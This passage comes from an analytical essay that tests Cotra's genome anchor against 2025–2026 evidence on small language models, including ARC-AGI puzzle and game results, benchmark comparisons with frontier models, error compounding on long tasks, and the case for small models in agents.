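4. The model proposes many answers to the real puzzle, and the program scores them and submits the best two.
5. The program discards the adapter and starts again on the next puzzle.

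A common adapter, LoRA, leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has 2 × 2,500 × 16 = 80,000 numbers to train instead of 6.25 million. This saves memory and limits how much training on a few examples can disturb the model.

The system in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) compares about 180 candidate answers per puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* reports that test-time training reached up to six times the accuracy of models only fine-tuned beforehand, in experiments that included a model with 8 billion parameters. But test-time training is not enough by itself. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, combined it with a search for programs that solve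 the puzzle, and the system solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

### NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model

NVARC, a team of two Nvidia researchers, won the 2025 contest. Their entry solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, and the next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. With 120 puzzles, the margin of error on the winning score is about eight points either way. According to NVARC, the entry used Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and an improved version of the 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model. The entry is therefore small, with a parameter count a little over five times Cotra's figure for the genome.

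Before the contest, NVARC used a series of increasingly strong open models to create 103,000 synthetic puzzles, then made 3.2 million altered versions of puzzles for training. Nvidia explains that long chains of thought would not fit into the contest's time limit, so the team moved the complex reasoning into puzzle production. The final model only had to recognize and adapt patterns.

NVARC's model solved a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after practising on a hundred thousand of the same type, which makes the result less impressive as a case of fast learning. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle without any training, although between two and ten people tried each one, so the average person would not score 100%. A genome also contains the results of long preparation, but it prepares an animal for a much broader range of tasks than puzzles on coloured grids.

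*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by mvakde, describes a small model trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples. The model scored 44% when trained on the puzzles together, but only 20% when trained on each one separately. More than half of its score therefore depended on what it learned from other puzzles, though the figures are mvakde's own and come from public puzzles.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no prior practice. It starts each puzzle with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone. The training minimizes the length of a description of the puzzle, which includes both the information in the network and the information needed to correct its errors, on the theory that a short description must have captured the rule. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solves 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes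 for each on a gaming graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC also uses a very large amount of computation per parameter. The card, an RTX 4070, can perform about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. Even if the program used only 3% of that, it would perform 12 million FLOP per parameter per second, close to the anchor's 13 million. The resemblance is only partial, because CompressARC uses this computation to change its parameters, while the anchor's model would run with fixed ones. Its ability to learn also comes from the design that Liao and Gu wrote, since the parameters start out random. That fits the earlier objection that a genome corresponds better to a model's code than to its weights.

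### Frontier scores on the same puzzles

Nvidia could fairly claim in 2025 that its small model had beaten much larger ones, but frontier models have since overtaken it by a wide margin. The R1 and Tiny Recursive Model scores in the table are those given earlier, and the GPT-5.6 score comes from Alberto's July 2026 commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The systems were not all tested on the same set of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

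| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-2, % | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 4 | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 8 | – |
| NVARC | 4 billion | 24 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | unknown | 31 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added software | unknown | 54 | $31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unknown | over 90 | – |

NVARC cost about $0.83 per solved puzzle, and Gemini 3 Pro cost $2.61. Added software from the company Poetiq makes the model check and revise its answers repeatedly.

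Frontier models may also have trained on ARC data. Chollet and colleagues noticed that a version of Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model and that this helps it, but they cannot say by how much. The gap between small and frontier models on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore partly due to differences in preparation.

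### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes much closer to Cotra's imagined game-player. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out both the rules and the goal. For each level, the score is

(actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

with a maximum of 1. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%.

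Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.1% on a game it had software for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the software had supplied skill at one game rather than a way to learn new ones. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. When it could also reuse its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

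The difference between those two scores shows how much this learning depends on the record in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the model's official score of 7.8% to a set-up that discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarizing older text, but it seems to have used the public games, so the comparison is inexact.

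So the ability that Cotra found missing in 2020 now exists, at least for short games, but no model known to be close to genome-sized has shown it. ARC Prize awarded its first prizes for open ARC-AGI-3 systems after a contest round that ended on 30 June 2026. All three winners used models with 27 or 31 billion parameters, about 40 times Cotra's figure. The winning team found that hand-made tools hurt its model's play and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. This suggests that the underlying model matters a great deal, but not that it needs at least 27 billion parameters.

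Astra's success also weakens the anchor's case for a long horizon. Cotra suggested that meta-learning had disappointed because models were too small, training episodes were too short, or both. OpenAI has not reported training any model on episodes that last for years. If Astra learned to learn from ordinary text and much shorter tasks, this kind of learning does not require data points that each span five years, and the anchor's training estimate is far too high.

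### Skills that take months

A puzzle or a short game tests learning over minutes or hours. Cotra's examples include guide dogs and circus animals, which train for weeks or months. She thought a transformative model might need to learn complex skills over months or years. Neither learning method described above extends easily to that length of time.

The difficulty with in-context learning is that a prompt can hold only so much experience. At three or four tokens a second, a prompt of a million tokens holds about 80 hours of experience, or two weeks of full-time work. After that, the software has to summarize or delete some of it. The winning ARC-AGI-3 system drops its oldest messages, which works for a game but would work poorly for learning a profession.

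Test-time training can store what it learns in weights, so it has no such limit in principle. But ARC puzzles come with correct answers to practise on, which most jobs lack. The contest systems also start afresh on every puzzle, so they never have to retain one skill while learning another. Forgetting could be a particular problem for small models, since Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning does more damage after very long pretraining.

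Learning a job over several months may be mostly a series of short lessons, each of which a model that can master a game in an hour could learn. Cotra suggested that some short-horizon skills might carry over to longer tasks. Testing this would require keeping a small model in one job for months, with the same reference material available throughout, and comparing its later work with its earlier work.

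## Where small models fall short of frontier models

A small model that stayed in one job for months would also have to complete each week's work, which current small models do poorly. They match larger models on some tests but score close to zero on others, and this unevenness does not show in an overall score.

### The latest overall scores

Artificial Analysis places models of different ages on a single scale, the Progress Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. The table combines Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which use the same version of the index.

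| Model (developer) | Total parameters, billions | Progress Index v1 |
|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B (Liquid AI) | 1.7 | 216 |
| MiniCPM5-2B (OpenBMB) | 2.6 | 221 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 3.7 | 242 |
| K2 Horizon 7B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 7 | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 | 254 |
| Qwen3.8 27B without reasoning (Alibaba) | 27 | 262 |
| Qwen3.8 27B at its highest reasoning setting | 27 | 303 |
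| Nanbeige4.3-33B (Nanbeige) | 33 | 306 |

K2 Horizon 7B has the highest score of any listed model below 8 billion parameters. It scores higher than Gemma 4 31B, which has more than four times as many parameters, but 43 points lower than the best mid-sized model. Qwen3.8 27B loses about as much (41 points) when its reasoning is switched off, so K2 Horizon 7B, which reasons at length, is about level with a 27-billion-parameter model that isn't reasoning.

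These lists stop at 40 billion parameters, but an older index gives some idea of how larger models compare. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted in August that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below two downloadable models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. MiniCPM5-2B scored 23 on version 4.1.1, which was probably the version Willison cited or a similar one. The roughly tenfold increase in size from MiniCPM5-2B to Qwen3.8 27B therefore came with 29 more points, and the roughly sixtyfold increase from Qwen to the largest model came with one more. All these models were trained differently, so size may not explain either difference.

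The Intelligence Index component scores below show where the small model trails larger ones. They come from version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis used in early September. Each row compares MiniCPM5-2B with a larger downloadable model on the same test.

| Test | Kind of work | MiniCPM5-2B | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Separate tasks from real jobs (rating) | 831 | 718 (Ling 3.0 Tiny, about 8 billion) |
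| τ³-Banking | Customer service with software tools | 21% | 21% (Ling 3.0 Tiny) |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Questions about long texts | 59% | 60% (Ling 3.0 Tiny) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 26% | 31% (Granite 4.2 8B) |
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long office projects (rating) | 438 | 485 (Ling 3.0 Tiny) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 9% | 16% (Gemma 4 12B) |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Work through a command line | 9% | 29% (Qwen3.5 9B) |
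| GDP.pdf | Professional documents | 1% | 2% (GPT-OSS-20B) |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 0% | – |

Leaked questions are less of a worry here than on GPQA-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the weight in version 4.2.

MiniCPM5-1B, which is closer to Cotra's 750 million parameters, does worse. It scores 9 in Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, which uses version 4.3.2, while Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro scores 26.

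### Office projects, terminals and large codebases

The widest measured gap to a frontier model is on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks with two to five tasks a week. The model gets thousands of source files, such as spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, but no internet access, and has up to 500 turns to produce the finished documents. Other language models check the work against a list of requirements and compare it with work by rival models.

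Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,720 for Claude Opus 5 in July, almost 1,300 points above MiniCPM5-2B's rating in September. If the ratings work like chess ratings, MiniCPM5-2B's work would beat Claude Opus 5's in about one comparison in 1,600. The two ratings are six weeks apart, and Artificial Analysis may have recalculated its ratings in between, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

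This result is directly relevant to the genome anchor because the files contain much of the information the tasks require, so a failure to memorize facts cannot alone explain a small model's poor score. The model still needs enough professional knowledge to identify the relevant files.

Terminal-Bench is also hard for small models. To complete a task, a model has to run commands, read the results and recover when something breaks. Success with simpler tools doesn't carry over well. LLMBase's *MiniCPM5-1B (Reasoning)*, which relays scores from Artificial Analysis, reports that the model scored 81% on a simulated customer service test for a telephone company and 0% on a hard version of Terminal-Bench. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced both tests with harder, more realistic ones. The larger MiniCPM5-2B scored only 21% on the new customer service test.

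Larger models also do poorly on this kind of work. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 out of 100 for knowledge work on version 5.0 of the index, but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The coding and science categories consist largely of long tasks in a terminal or a software project.

In large codebases, a model must find the relevant files before it can change anything. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* gives these scores, most of which OpenBMB measured itself:

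| Test | MiniCPM5-2B, % | Qwen3.5-4B, % |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 8.6 | 25.8 |

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, with longer repairs that often span several files. MiniCPM5-2B scores 32 points lower on Pro than on Verified, while Qwen3.5-4B scores only five points lower. One explanation is that OpenBMB trained MiniCPM5-2B mostly on short repairs like those in Verified. Its training data may also have included some of Verified's public problems.

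### Long documents and expert questions

Small models fail almost every task in GDP.pdf, but the marking exaggerates their weakness. The test has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages, or about 46 pages each. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to pass the task. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. It would pass about 1% of tasks, which is MiniCPM5-2B's score. Under the same assumption, a model with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about half.

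MiniCPM5-2B also has a disadvantage unrelated to its size, because it accepts only text, while models that accept images receive pictures of the pages, including their charts and layout. GPT-OSS-20B, which is also text-only, passes just 2% despite having eight times as many parameters.

Scores on AA-LCR suggest that small models can learn to handle long texts. MiniCPM5-2B scores 59%, one point behind a model three times its size. MiniCPM5-1B, which OpenBMB released less than four months earlier, scored 3.7% on what was probably an earlier version of the test. The newer model has about two and a half times as many parameters, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the whole jump. Performance on long texts is still uneven, since Qwen3.5-4B beats MiniCPM5-2B on three of the four tests of very long input that eWeek mentions.

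Scores on expert questions rise more steadily with size. On Humanity's Last Exam, MiniCPM5-1B scores 6.5%, MiniCPM5-2B 9% and Gemma 4 12B 16%. Some of these questions require rare facts, which small models can't store in large numbers, and others require long specialist reasoning. The physics research problems in CritPt depend more on reasoning, and MiniCPM5-2B solves none of them, so high scores in competition mathematics haven't carried over to this kind of problem.

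### Changes in wording and format

A program that uses a language model needs output it can parse every time. William Oliveira's *Less Is More* (2026) describes how hard it was to get this from small models in his word-guessing game for Android phones. He wanted the model to invent a complete puzzle in a standard data format, with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints.

The models, which included Qwen3-0.6B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, added stray formatting marks, translated the field names into the player's language and chose words of the wrong length. They sometimes misread the language code "pt" but handled "Brazilian Portuguese" correctly. They were more likely to follow an instruction when it was preceded by "CRITICAL" or "NEVER". After five days and four complete rewrites of the instructions, Oliveira took the words from a prepared list instead and had the model write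 only three short hints, with a backup in case it failed.

Oliveira says that large models almost always return valid data when asked, but he ran only small ones, so his study doesn't measure the gap. In the earlier experiment with rewritten arithmetic problems, adding two clauses to each problem cut a small Microsoft model's score by almost half, while GPT-4o lost only seven points. Newer small models reason at length and may be less fragile, but MiniCPM5-1B still scores only 49.3% on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions about an answer's form and content.

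### How small errors add up

An occasional mistake barely affects the score on a test of separate questions, but it can ruin a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | Steps for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.7% | 69 |
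| 99.9% | 90.5% | 60.6% | 693 |

On a test of 198 questions, a model that is right 99% of the time makes about two mistakes, and one that is right 99.9% of the time usually makes none. But if those are the models' accuracies on each step of a longer task, the second can complete tasks ten times as long. This helps explain how a small model can come close to a frontier model on short questions and fall far behind on AA-Briefcase.

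Errors can matter less in real tasks, because a model may notice and fix them. If the 99% model repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it does as well as the 99.9% model. Unit tests help it do this in programming, but a wrong figure in a market analysis may go unnoticed until the work is finished.

A model can fail at a long task because it plans badly, lacks facts, or makes slips while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the slips in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by supplying the plan and the facts. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, and on every turn they told it which words to look up. The model only had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total.

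In initial tests without a chain of thought, most of the Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns. Even the 32-billion-parameter model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

Accuracy per turn also declined as the task went on, so the formula pⁿ overestimates how often these models succeed. To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. The record's length could not explain this, and larger models were still affected.

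When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought, their earlier errors no longer made new ones more likely. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps within one turn. GPT-5 completed over 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, while large models that answered directly completed only a few.

The first result is evidence against the architecture reading of the anchor, because larger models did better even when they needed no knowledge or planning of their own. The effect of reasoning weakens that evidence, since a small model can also reason at length. But adding numbers from a list is much simpler than office work, and the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning would help a small model with office work.

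### The case for small models in agents

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually with tools. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that small models are good enough for most of the steps agents take. It counts most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small.

The argument starts from how narrow those steps are. A developer uses detailed instructions to confine a general model to a few jobs, such as filling in a form for another program. A small model trained on only those jobs could do them just as well, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the running cost. It could also learn a single output format, which would avoid many of the failures Oliveira ran into. The training examples would come from the agent's own records.

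*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) gives good evidence, on one narrow task, that small models can outperform frontier models. Christou and Tsoumakas trained small models to identify how two people or things in a passage are related, such as a person and their birthplace. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of relations a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 0.83 on general text, compared with 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.69 for GPT-5.4.

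The frontier models had no training or examples for the task, so this comparison favours the small model. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that only classifies text, also beat both frontier models after training on the task. Christou and Tsoumakas conclude that the advantage came from adapting a model to the task. Their result supports using small models for fixed jobs, but a transformative model would have to take on new ones.

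*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* recommends a mixed system for tasks that need general reasoning or open conversation, with small models used by default and a large one called when necessary. In one of the paper's designs, the large model directs the work and the small ones carry out parts of it.

Such a system can work well, but its success may depend on the few hard steps. Suppose a task has 90 routine steps, which a small model gets right 99.9% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which it gets right 80% of the time. Alone, it completes the task about 10% of the time. If a large model takes over the hard steps and gets each right 99% of the time, the success rate rises to 83%. The small model still does nine tenths of the steps, but the system depends on the large one, so it could transform the economy without supporting the anchor's parameter count.

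Another design uses only small specialist models, and ordinary code decides which one acts. For the anchor, the parameters of all the specialists should count together, so ten separate models with 2.5 billion parameters each would count as 25 billion. Small adapters on one shared model would avoid most of that increase. But people would still have to write the controlling code for each new kind of work, and that code would supply the general planning the small models lack.

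### How much of the gap comes from size

Comparisons within one model family are the best evidence of how size affects performance, because the models probably share much of their training. In the K2 Horizon family, the model with 7 billion parameters scores 21 points higher on the Progress Index than the one with 3.7 billion. A mixture-of-experts version with 36 billion parameters scores 18 points higher than the 7-billion model, though it uses only 4 billion parameters for each token.

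Differences in training can matter more than size. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B has a third fewer parameters than the company's older LFM2.5-2.6B but scores 45 points higher (216 against 171). MiniCPM5-2B leads Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B by 44 points. At around 2 billion parameters, better training has added about twice as many points as the near-doubling in size from K2 Horizon 3.7B to 7B.

The terminal scores show the same pattern. Qwen3.5-4B solved 25.8% of Terminal-Bench in OpenBMB's tests, and Qwen3.5 9B solved 29% in Artificial Analysis' tests. The larger model has about twice as many parameters but scored only about three points higher. MiniCPM5-2B is a little over half the size of Qwen3.5-4B but solved only a third as many tasks, so its low score is probably due more to its training than to its size.

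Training is a less convincing explanation for the gap in factual recall, which has barely narrowed in three years for models of a fixed size. Small models do worse on expert questions partly because they recall fewer facts. Their unreliability with formats looks easier to fix for any one job than for instructions they have never seen.

AA-Briefcase is the hardest case to assess. No small model in the September comparison came close to Claude Opus 5, but frontier developers have also spent far more on training for long tasks. Separating the effect of size from the effect of training would require giving models of several sizes the same text, the same teachers and the same practice at long projects.
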